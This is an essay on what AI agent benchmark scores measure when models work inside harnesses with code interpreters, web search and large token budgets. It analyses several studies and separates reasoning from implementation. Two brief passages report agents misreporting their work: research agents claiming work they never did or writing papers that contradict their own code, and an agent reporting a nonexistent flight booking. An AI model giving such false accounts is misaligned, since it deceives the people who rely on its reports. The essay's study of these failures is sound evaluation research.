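# What scores measure when AI agents are tested with code, search and large token budgets

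## What happens when an AI agent takes a test

An AI agent is a language model that uses software to work through a task in steps, whereas an ordinary chatbot replies once. The model only reads and writes text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, acts on some of that text by running a program, searching the web or editing a file, then passes the result back to the model. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking each one. The result usually appears as a single number beside the model's name, and most readers take it as a fact about that model.

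When a test consisted of a question and a reply, it was fairly safe to read the score as a measure of the model. Many tests now provide tools for running code and searching the web, and a token budget large enough to read and write the equivalent of several long novels on one task. The score then depends on much besides the model, which is easiest to see by following a single attempt.

### One attempt, turn by turn

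FrontierMath is a set of 338 mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* includes the full prompt that the model receives, so the rules are public even though most of the problems are private. Suppose a problem asks for a whole number.

The harness first assembles the prompt from the instructions, the limits, a description of the tools and the problem. FrontierMath offers two tools, one that runs Python programs and one that submits an answer. Other harnesses put much more in the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, places before the user's request. This includes instructions written for the particular model, definitions of tools (among them a command line, a planning tool and web search), a note on file permissions and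 network access, and the name of the agent's working folder.

The prompt reaches the model as tokens, short pieces of text coded as integers, and the model produces more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its input. On our problem, the model might write a plan and then call Python with a program that counts some small cases. The harness, not the model, runs the program and appends the output to the prompt. It then sends back the longer prompt, which now includes the problem, the plan, the program and the result, and the model generates the next step. Some harnesses add planning or checking stages to this loop, but even the basic version can repeat hundreds of times on one task.

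Minor tool rules can decide what happens during a test. FrontierMath's Python tool returns only what a program prints, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. If a program finds the right count but doesn't print it, the model gets nothing back, and a program that reuses a variable from the previous call fails. Each program has 30 seconds to run. The prompt includes several lines of warnings about these rules, which have nothing to do with mathematics.

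The prompt's length is also limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for it, a process called compaction. Cruder harnesses drop the oldest text. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that a model may fail a long task only because the harness cut an early observation, and finish the same task when the harness can retrieve old material.

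An attempt ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. In FrontierMath, the submission is a short Python function that returns the answer. If the model hasn't submitted by 660,000 tokens, the harness forces it to do so in its next message, and at 1,000,000 tokens the conversation stops. Wrong and missing answers both score zero, so a model that runs out of tokens one step from the solution gets the same score as one that never understood the problem.

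Such endings are common in some tests. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with a one-hour limit on each attempt. On the clinical calculations, 15% of attempts ended with no answer. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at these calculations in a harness called ZeroClaw. In Codex and Claude Code, the same model usually delivered something that could be marked. Other attempts overran the context window or stopped on an error. About 14% of the answers to the calculations appeared only in the agent's closing message and not in the file where the task asked for them, and a stricter marking rule would have changed the ranking of the harnesses.

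### Tools, budgets and repeated runs

FrontierMath's Python tool is a code interpreter that runs programs the model writes and returns their output. A search tool takes a query and returns material from the web, which gives the model facts it may never have learned. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write on one attempt, though tests count tokens differently. FrontierMath's budget of a million tokens covers input and output together. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a companion test on unsolved problems that also allows a million tokens but counts only output, and the harness compacts the history as needed.

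The companion test, which Epoch AI launched in July 2026, also supplies Python, a command line and web search. It comes close to an unconstrained setting, meaning one where the model has a code interpreter, web search and either no token cap or one far above normal use. Even in an unconstrained setting, the model must still answer in the required format, and the harness determines what is kept during compaction.

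A configuration is one model in one harness, with a fixed set of tools, limits and settings. Developers often test a model in its native harness, the one they built for it, such as Codex for OpenAI's models or Claude Code for Anthropic's. A native harness may show a model at its best, but it is not neutral. Codex, for example, includes different instructions for different models.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records each attempt and grades it. A grader may check what the agent said or the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent that books flights can report a booking that does not exist in the database, and a grader that reads only the report will pass it.

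Finally, the same configuration can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The harness samples each reply from a range of possible replies, and an early difference can change the rest of the attempt. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. Rerunning an unchanged configuration on the same tasks shows how large a gap chance alone could produce. Wang and colleagues ran every pairing three times. One of them, the model Gemma4-26B-A4B in Claude Code, averaged 0.10 on browser tasks with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, so a single run would be a poor guide to its average score.

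### What a harness is, formally

Wang and colleagues formalize the loop by defining a harness $h$ as a triple of procedures $(C_h, U_h, T_h)$. At step $t$ the attempt has a state $s_t$, which contains the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. The harness repeats the loop as long as $T_h(s_t) = 0$.

The first procedure builds the context, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$, which is everything the model sees at that step. The model $m$ then produces an output drawn from its response distribution, $a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$. The second procedure, $U_h$, carries out that output in the environment of task $x$, collects the observation $o_t$ and updates the state:

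$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(s_t, a_t; x).$$

The third, $T_h$, ends the attempt. The task's marking rule then scores the complete record of the attempt from 0 to 1. Under this definition, an agent is the pair $(m, h)$, and the score applies to $m$ and $h$ together.

In the FrontierMath attempt, $C_h$ produced the prompt, $U_h$ ran the Python and $T_h$ enforced the million-token limit. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), also describes an agent as a model plus a harness, but divides the harness further, into observation, context, control, action, state and verification.

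The model has access to $c_t$ but never to $s_t$. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, stress that the model keeps no memory between steps except what the harness gives back to it. They also call error recovery a property of the harness and not of the model, which seems too strong. When a program crashes, the harness delivers the error message, but the model reads it and repairs the program.

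$U_h$ can also change a score when the model's output stays the same. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a tool call with a stray comma. A strict harness rejects the call as malformed, while a lenient one repairs it and continues, so the model may pass with one harness and fail with the other.

### Reasoning and implementation

People who read these scores mostly want to know about reasoning, in the sense of finding a correct approach to a problem. Solving the problem also takes implementation, which means carrying out the approach without slips. The two are easy to separate in some tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that involves almost nothing but implementation. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running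 total, so it had no approach to find and no fact to recall. Nearly all the models got the first step right, yet even the best performer in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out intermediate thoughts. Models that wrote them out lasted far longer.

A little arithmetic shows why slips weigh so heavily on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently, and never corrects itself, then it can complete about

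$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps with probability $s$. For an even chance of success, 99% accuracy per step gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. Two models with the same grasp of a problem could therefore score very differently on a long one. The formula is only a guide, since Sinha and colleagues also found that models without written-out thinking made more errors once their own earlier errors were sitting in the history.

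Researchers can disagree about how to label an actual failure. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which transferring a stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. Beyond a certain size, accuracy collapsed to near zero, even with plenty of token budget left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the collapse came at roughly the same point. They took this as evidence of a limit in reasoning, because the models could not follow logical steps reliably. Sinha and colleagues attribute the same failures to mistakes in executing a plan the models already had. The two groups agree about what happened but disagree about whether following a long procedure faithfully is part of reasoning.

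Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the Apple test had failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing". He asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and most attempts succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. Writing out the 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000 tokens at his estimate of ten per move. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution, which is a fault in the test. His main argument is weaker than it looks, because he concedes that the collapse on Tower of Hanoi came well before any token limit, and he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is also a textbook exercise, so a model could produce it from memory with little reasoning.

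A model can know a method but be unable to carry it out without running code. In an experiment in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two models kept a successful program and its output in their history but could no longer run code. Their accuracy stayed below half a percent, and chances to revise their answers did not help.

Other researchers have tried to use a rule to separate failures of execution from missing knowledge. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) samples continuations from a point in a partial solution. The obstacle counts as one of execution if at least one continuation succeeds, and as missing knowledge otherwise. The paper says that no finite sample can settle where the true boundary between the two lies. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, ten tries will all fail about 60% of the time, but a hundred tries will almost never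 all fail, so the label depends partly on the number of samples.

Sorting failures by hand or by category has a similar problem. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, attributes 63.3% of roughly 6,900 failures to "cognitive" causes and 36.7% to tools. The cognitive group includes misreading the task and stopping before the evidence is sufficient. The tool group includes attempts where the model never called a tool, which made up 40.1% of the failures of OpenAI's o3 Pro, but these could just as well be called bad judgement. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three kinds of failure that a benchmark normally records as "incorrect": mathematical errors, code that does not run, and replies that break the format rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the format rules unusually often, by adding prose where the test allowed only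 code.

### Who earned the score

In an extreme case, a score can contain no information about the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited a test in which agents download trade records page by page from a faulty service, remove duplicates and submit the clean set. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, tied at 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness itself had been retrying failed requests, turning the pages, removing the duplicates and submitting the result. The marking also gave invented records the same score as correct ones. The researchers then had the models make these decisions and marked the submissions against the true records. Neither change worked alone, but with both in place, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

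From this the researchers derive three conditions for reading a score as evidence about a model. The model has to make the decisions that the test claims to measure, the marking has to respond to correct work, and the report has to show how results vary between runs. But because the repair took work away from the harness, the models now had to write out the full set of cleaned records themselves, and the score again depended partly on implementation. The researchers acknowledge that for the weakest models, a zero may reflect failure to copy out the data as well as poor decisions.

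Most benchmarks fall between the case where a script ties with Claude and a pure test of the model. In the medical comparison, the harness and its fit with particular models accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, and this share will differ with other models, harnesses and tasks. So when two agents score differently, how much of the difference can we credit to the models?

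## The argument for removing limits on tools and tokens

Evaluators can attribute more of a difference in scores to the models themselves by removing other possible causes. A model without tools may understand a problem and still get it wrong because it makes an arithmetic mistake, misremembers a formula or runs out of tokens halfway through a derivation. With a code interpreter, web search and plenty of tokens, it should be able to avoid all three. If one model still does better than another, the argument goes, the difference probably lies in their reasoning.

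Limits on tools and tokens can hide a model's ability. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) is a collection of 100 questions that draw on recent mathematical research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of them with web search but no code interpreter. It often used up its tokens on repeated searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. With a code interpreter and a higher effort setting, it answered every question and solved 90. Because both settings changed at once, the interpreter may not account for all 22 extra solutions.

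Obstacles can also distort comparisons between models. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) draw on a problem from developmental psychology, where a child may have an ability but fail a test of it because the test is hard in other ways. They compared more and less demanding ways of testing language models on the same abilities, such as analogical reasoning and judging whether sentences are grammatical. The more demanding methods produced lower scores, and the drop was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. If agent tests work the same way, removing obstacles would raise every model's score and shrink gaps that had little to do with the ability being tested.

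### Who makes the argument

Benchmark designers tend to argue for removing one obstacle at a time. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026) tests calculations for the heat protection of hypersonic vehicles. In one condition, the model writes out each numerical expression and a Python interpreter evaluates it, which, according to the paper, "isolates formula and reasoning failures from arithmetic failures". In another, the model gets a one-page sheet of the 20 most common formulas. Comparing a model's results with and without this help shows where it goes wrong. That is a weaker claim than saying that the score gap between two models with interpreters measures their reasoning.

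*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies similar thinking to scientific research. Agents were asked to write follow-ups to 15 papers, in directions that scientists had proposed for their own work. The agents had no time limit and could use the internet. They also started with the code and data they needed, so that the test would separate the ability to pursue a new direction from the ability to rebuild old work. None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or because its paper didn't match its own code and logs. With many of the obstacles gone, many of the remaining failures were not failures of reasoning, since an agent that invents a result may still have had a good plan.

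McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute make the case for large token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They compare testing a model with a tight budget and a single chance to submit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. A model that fails under these limits may have run out of tokens. They recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, and they warn that putting every model in the same harness does not guarantee that each one performs at its best. They do not conclude that a score obtained with a generous budget measures only reasoning.

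The boldest version of the argument comes from critics of the Apple puzzle study rather than from benchmark designers. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that the models in that study were "not failing at reasoning, but at execution". In their tests, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable river-crossing puzzles logically impossible when it had no tools, but solved far larger ones with Python. Lawsen drew the same conclusion from his Tower of Hanoi programs.

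### A worked example

Suppose an attempt succeeds only if the model finds a correct approach and then carries it out. Let $R$ be the probability that it finds one, and $I$ the probability that it carries out an approach it has found. Its chance of success is then

$$S = R \times I.$$

In a hypothetical example, Model A finds a correct approach to 80% of problems and Model B to 60%, so their reasoning differs by 20 points. Without tools, A carries out its approaches correctly 90% of the time and B 60%.

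| Setting | A's implementation | B's implementation | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 90% | 60% | 72% | 36% | 36 points |
| Tools that help somewhat | 95% | 75% | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| Perfect implementation | 100% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Without tools, A scores twice as high as B, which makes its advantage in reasoning look much larger than it is. With perfect implementation, the gap shrinks to 20 points, the true difference in their reasoning. Tools that help only somewhat leave the gap at 31 points, even though they improve B's implementation by 15 points and A's by only 5.

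We can split any such gap into two parts:

$$S_A - S_B = (R_A - R_B)\,\frac{I_A + I_B}{2} + (I_A - I_B)\,\frac{R_A + R_B}{2}.$$

The first term comes from the difference in reasoning and the second from the difference in implementation. Without tools, reasoning accounts for 15 points of the gap and implementation for 21. With the imperfect tools, the figures are 17 and 14, so implementation still accounts for nearly half the gap.

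Two models' scores can show which one reasons better even if neither implements every approach correctly, as long as both do so at the same rate. Suppose model A finds a correct approach to 80% of problems and model B to 60%. If both implement 75% of those approaches correctly, they score 60% and 45%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the order and the ratio between the scores stay the same. A tool that helps one model more than the other can reverse the order. If B implemented 95% of its approaches correctly and A only 70%, B would score 57% and A 56%.

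The formula assumes that tools leave the reasoning rate $R$ unchanged, which favors the argument. But a program that works through small cases can reveal a pattern the model had missed, and a search can find the whole approach. The tool then also changes the reasoning rate, so even with perfect implementation, the scores would not match the models' unaided reasoning rates of 80% and 60%.

### What the argument takes for granted

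The gap in scores matches the gap in reasoning only if three conditions hold. First, the tools must bring implementation close to its ceiling for every model in the comparison. Second, no limit can still be binding, meaning that it changes the score by stopping attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Third, using the tools must not require a skill on which the models differ, because then the test would only replace one kind of implementation with another.

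The best evidence that implementation is near its ceiling comes from studies of failed attempts. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which presents a curated collection of agent tasks, audits frontier models' failures on hard tasks. Wrong factual answers, algorithmic bugs and code changes that broke hidden tests were the main failures for every model in every harness. The paper attributes them to gaps in comprehension, domain knowledge and reasoning. This roughly fits the argument, although an algorithmic bug could just as well be an implementation error.

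Other failure counts look less uniform. *UniACE* (2026) attributes 71.6% of Qwen3-235B's failures to reasoning. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it attributes 31.8% to reasoning and 37.8% to parsing failures, where the harness could not interpret the model's output. Comparing the two models would partly measure how well they follow a format.

Some limits make success impossible. In the Apple study, Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens, which Khan and colleagues estimate is too few to write out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks. But the cap can't explain the failures on smaller puzzles.

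Removing a cap also does not guarantee that the model will use the extra resources. *gwBenchmarks* (2026), a set of problems in gravitational-wave astronomy, set no limit on resources but required agents to try at least 20 approaches. Of 87 scorecards, 32 stopped at exactly 20 and another 37 at between 21 and 24. The required minimum had in effect become a cap, and the paper does not present its results as comparisons at equal compute. Lee and colleagues found that agents with no time limit often ended the session before they had a complete submission, so they relaunched each agent for up to five rounds and asked it to assess the state of its own work. Stopping early limits what an agent can achieve, and it is hard to say whether that reflects a limit in its reasoning.

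The assumption about skill with tools seems to hold better when comparing strong models with each other than when comparing strong models with weak ones. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), models could use a calculator and two tools for running code. Those with fewer than 14 billion parameters failed mostly because they wrote incomplete expressions or picked the wrong tool, such as a calculator for the Tower of Hanoi. Frontier models failed mostly because of errors in logic, at least on the harder problems.

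Even capable models differ in how often they use a tool, though. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, gave two of them an interpreter. Claude Sonnet 5 called it on 66% of problems and GPT-5.4 mini on 18%, and neither model's scores changed by more than the study's margin. Perhaps arithmetic wasn't holding them back. But GPT-5.4 mini rarely used the interpreter, so the result doesn't show how it would have scored if it had been required to.

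Scores are harder to interpret when a model uses its tools to check its own work. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o4-mini Python and a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Both models began with a flawed plan. GPT-4o ran its plan and submitted an invalid solution, whereas o4-mini simulated its plan, found that it failed and switched to one that worked. The two had done equally well on smaller puzzles. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, and they may well be right, but this was a case study and not a measurement. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) suggests another reading. It compares models that answer a logic puzzle directly with models that make moves, check the board and correct themselves. Iterating in this way raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking from 28.6% to 33.3% on the same 84 puzzles, and raised the scores of models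 without such reasoning by up to 30 points. The paper treats depth of reasoning and this kind of iteration as distinct capabilities. If that is right, a test with tools measures both, and removing further limits will not separate the two.

### TheoPhysEval

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), a physics benchmark, tests these assumptions with almost everything allowed. It contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. Most ask the solver to adapt a known technique to a new case, which the researchers call "turning the crank", and the problems are not major open questions.

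One problem asks for the Page time of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. The expected route is to find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations, and write a program to solve them numerically, taking care where they break down. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, an error that a code interpreter would not catch.

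Chandra and colleagues gave agents these tools because physicists have them, not to isolate reasoning. On the "realistic" track, agents could search the web and write and run code. On the "isolated" track, they could run code but not search the web. (*PRL-BENCH* (Miao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), another physics test, also allowed a code interpreter but barred search.) There was no cap on tokens or cost. Most tasks had an 8-hour cutoff, and a set of linked problems had 20 hours in total. The team converted every symbolic answer to numbers so that marking would not depend on a language model's judgement. Each agent ran once on each track.

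| Agent | With web search | Without web search | Tokens used with search (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 98% | 92% | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 92% | 92% | 211 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 68% | 62% | 607 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 54% | 50% | 1,026 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 42% | 52% | 972 |

DeepSeek used about 27 times as many tokens as Astra, so the weaker agents were clearly not short of tokens overall. A cap would also have hurt Astra, the leader. With search, Astra used more than a million tokens on 14 of the 50 problems, counting text it reread at each step, and it solved all 14. The only problem it missed, which no agent solved on either track, asks for a differential equation that reproduces a plotted curve. The reference answer uses fractional derivatives and a time delay, which the researchers admit might seem unfair.

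With search, Astra scored 6 points higher than Opus, a gap of just three problems. Without search, the two agents tied. On the first problem, Opus kept hitting its maximum output length and never delivered a valid answer, though it solved the same problem without search. On the second, it took its starting data from a related paper instead of using the data specified in the prompt, a mistake it did not make without search. On the third, it drew a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges, both with and without search. Only the third error looks like a plain failure of reasoning. The first came from a limit on output length that remained even though the test had no token cap, and the second came from careless use of a source.

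GLM's results show how little can be concluded from a single run. It scored 10 points higher without search, but most of the gap came from four linked problems on electronic structure. GLM solved all four without search, but with search it made a sign error early in the set and got all four wrong. On the other 46 problems, it solved 22 without search and 21 with it. Chandra and colleagues say that the changes between tracks are well within the statistical uncertainty, and they urge readers to keep the single run in mind.

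The harnesses were not equally matched to the models. Astra, Opus and Gemini each ran in their native harness, while the two open-weight models, DeepSeek and GLM, ran in harnesses built by other companies. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that other pairings might perform better and invite readers to try them. An obvious candidate was DeepSeek's own harness, which Lee and colleagues had used with a different DeepSeek model. The 38-point gap between Opus and DeepSeek therefore reflects both the difference between the models and how well each fits its harness, and the study's design does not separate the two.

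Chandra and colleagues define an agent as a model with a harness, and their central conclusion is about frontier agents. But they shorten "GPT-6-Astra with Codex" to "Astra" and do the same for the other pairings, so a sentence about a pairing reads like one about a model. They also suggest that some frontier models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. Agents could run scripts on both tracks, though, so the scores measure what a model can calculate when it has an interpreter and a harness.

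Chandra and colleagues' claim about memory is better supported. Most agents did nearly as well without search, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from the literature, and the researchers infer that leading models have memorized much of it. Codex and Claude Code are general programming harnesses, so they are unlikely to have supplied formulas from string theory. Other sources are possible, however. The prompts for the electronic-structure set came with some key references, and some of the specialists had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so the researchers cannot rule out that answers leaked.

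## What a code interpreter removes and what it adds

A code interpreter relieves the model of calculation and search, but the model then has to turn the problem into a program and understand the output. In a typical puzzle, the model must give each node of a network one of four colors so that no two connected nodes match, or establish that no such coloring exists. Without an interpreter, it has to try out colorings in text, and one overlooked connection ruins the answer. With an interpreter, it can pass the network to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches such possibilities systematically. But it must describe every connection correctly, keep the program within its time limit, print the coloring and submit it in the right format.

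In the formula $S = R \times I$, an interpreter replaces $I$, the probability that the model carries out a correct approach, with $T$, the probability that it writes a working program and delivers the result. A model gains from the tool only if its $T$ is higher than its $I$. Two models can differ more or less in $T$ than in $I$, so the same interpreter can narrow the score gap between one pair of models and widen it between another.

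### Solving a Rubik's cube by program

*CubeBench* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, late 2025) shows how much of a score can come from search. Models received a scrambled Rubik's cube as a string of 54 letters, one for each sticker. In the main setting, the agent wrote Python programs that could turn the cube's faces and check the result, with a limit of 20 steps and 30 minutes. In a second setting, it could only send lists of turns planned beforehand. Of 20 cubes that were one to four turns from solved, GPT-5, then a leading model, solved 75% with code and 25% without.

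GPT-5's programs mostly tried out sequences of turns. On average they made about 27,000 times as many turns as the shortest solution needed, compared with 73 times when the model had to plan in advance. There are 12 possible turns, so a program has to check at most 20,736 sequences of four turns, which takes little time. For eight turns the number is about 430 million, and no model solved a cube eight or more turns from the solution. Grok-4 hardly searched, and it solved 20% of cubes with code and 30% without it, a difference of only two cubes.

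Gao and colleagues then supplied a ready-made cube solver, which removed the need to search. The solver required the 54 letters in a different order from the one in the test. In the version where the agent had to convert the order itself, GPT-5 succeeded 95% of the time on the easy cubes, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% and Claude Sonnet 4 35%. When the tool did the conversion, all three solved every cube, including the hardest. The 60-point gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 therefore came from handling the tool and had little to do with knowing how to solve a cube. Conversion may not explain the whole gap, because Sonnet 4 succeeded 85% of the time on the harder cubes, which require the same conversion.

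With both search and conversion removed, all three models scored 100%. That eliminated the implementation gap, but also nearly everything the test could measure.

### Which gaps close and which widen

In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison in May 2026. Their benchmark has 329 problems of 39 types, such as coloring networks, placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and scheduling golfers into groups. The model must either produce an object that meets every condition or report that none exists, and a solver checks the answer. Twelve models attempted each problem once without tools and once with up to eight rounds of tool use in Python, where general-purpose solvers were available.

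The table covers nine of the models and gives the percentage of problems each one solved. The last column is the full score with Python. The three columns before it count only problems solved within one, two or four rounds.

| Model | Without Python | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 19.5 | 41.0 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 3.3 | 30.4 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
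| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 33.7 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 7.9 | 28.0 | 45.3 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 23.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 13.1 | 23.4 | 31.0 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5 | 1.5 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |

Pati and colleagues treat the first six models as the frontier group. Python narrowed the gap between the best and worst of these from 48 points to 19. In the ranking of all twelve models, Sonnet rose from eleventh to fourth and Opus from fifth to second, while Grok dropped from second to fifth.

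Other gaps grew, such as Opus's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was 3 points without Python and 36 with it. Python removed some of DeepSeek's failures but added others. Without Python, 135 of its attempts failed because the reply hit the limit on output length. With Python, only 11 did, but 57 ran out of rounds and another 27 ended in a reply that the grader could not interpret. DeepSeek solved just six more problems with Python than without it. On an easier version of the benchmark, Python lowered its score from 82.7% to 71.8%, so the work of using Python caused more failures there than the work it replaced.

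Sonnet gained the most, 52 points, but it ran without extended thinking, the reasoning a model can write out at length before it replies. It could still write out some reasoning in its reply. Without Python, it correctly judged whether a solution existed on 72% of the problems, but it usually submitted an object that broke one of the conditions. Most of those failures disappeared once it could use programs to build the object. Pati and colleagues conclude that Python supplied computation that extended thinking would otherwise have provided. The result doesn't show how much Python would add with extended thinking turned on, but the gain would probably be smaller.

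GPT-5.5 showed the same substitution at a high reasoning setting. With Python, its thinking fell from about 8,800 tokens per problem to about 2,000, while its score rose by 14 points. The argument for removing limits depends on the assumption that tools take over only the implementation, but here the model also did much less of its reasoning in text.

Python helped Opus partly by keeping its replies within the output limit. Replies that ran too long accounted for 128 of its 189 failures without tools, but only 4 with Python. The nominal limit was 16,384 tokens for every model, but it evidently did not restrict them all equally, since Qwen3.6-Plus averaged about 52,000 output tokens per problem without tools. A higher limit might have raised Opus's score even without an interpreter.

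A score can also rise without a gain in ability. Llama appears to have improved by 23 points with Python, but it succeeded on 96% of the problems that have no solution and only 4% of those that have one. Always answering "no solution" would score 30.7%, about a point less than Llama did. The interpreter seems to have changed Llama's guesses without changing its ability to construct solutions.

### How many rounds the model gets

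Pati and colleagues did not rerun the models with smaller budgets. They replayed the recorded attempts and counted a success only if the model had reached it in time. If $v_i$ is 1 when the answer to problem $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is the number of rounds the model used, then the score for a budget of $k$ rounds on $N$ problems is

$$\mathrm{SIM@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \,\mathbf{1}\{r_i \le k\},$$

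where the last term is 1 if the model finished within $k$ rounds and 0 if it took longer.

The replayed scores are a lower bound on what the models could do under a round limit, because the models never knew how many rounds they had. A model that knew it had only one round could skip its experiments, or ignore Python and answer directly. At one round, the replay gives GPT-5.5 a score of 19.5%, although it solved 66.9% of the problems without tools. The low scores on the left of the table therefore reflect when each model tends to finish more than what it could do under a tight limit.

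Even so, the eight-round limit affected the ranking. With a limit of four, Grok would beat Sonnet by 12 points, but with eight, Sonnet wins by 4. Sonnet's score more than doubled between rounds four and eight and showed no sign of leveling off, so a limit of 16 might have changed the order again. Even when models have an interpreter, a limit can still hold down their scores, and it affects models that work by trial and error the most.

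The rule for submitting answers had a similar effect at the top of the ranking. When a model did not formally submit an answer, the harness searched its last message for one. Of GPT-5.5's 266 successes, 67 came from answers found this way. If the harness had counted all such answers as wrong, Opus would have come first and GPT-5.5 third.

### Newer models with code and the web

By September 2026 the models were much stronger, but a comparison from that month shows the same mixture of effects. In *The Endless Exam*, Zhang (2026) asked models to construct mathematical objects that were as large or as good as possible, such as a graph with many nodes and short paths between all of them. The score compares each object with a reference, either the best published construction or one found by a search program. A model that matches every reference scores 100, and there is no upper limit.

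| Model | Without tools | With code and web access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.90 | 143.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.81 | 180.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.85 | 119.35 |

Tools cut Astra's lead over Luna from 57 points to 24 and moved Opus from 22 points behind Astra to 37 points ahead. Of those 37 points, 26 come from one problem, which is to find a large set of strings in which any three differ from one another in at least one position. Opus found 531,441 strings, 27 times the reference, while Astra found 177,147, or 9 times the reference. Because the scale has no upper limit, one very high-scoring answer out of 69 can decide which model comes first.

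The results for each type of problem are more informative than the totals. In one type, the model places points in a square or triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. This is hard to do by thought alone, but a program can repeatedly move the points and check for an improvement. With tools, Luna's average on these ten problems rose from 0.20 to 2.27 times the reference, slightly ahead of Astra's 2.14, although Astra had been far ahead without them.

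On another group of five problems, which ask for large sets of numbers that contain no solutions to a given equation, Astra's lead over Luna more than doubled. Luna scored zero on two problems, once because its answer was invalid and once because its run exceeded the memory limit. It had produced valid answers to both problems without tools.

Zhang gave the models code and web access together and lifted the limit on total output, so the gains cannot be attributed to the interpreter alone. On the 30 problems with a published record, Astra matched 29 of the records and beat none. Looking up the best known constructions would produce the same result. TheoPhysEval could isolate the effect of search because its agents had an interpreter on both tracks, but The Endless Exam cannot isolate the effect of either tool. Each model also attempted each problem only once per setting, so the smaller differences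 could be due to chance.

### Learning from the results

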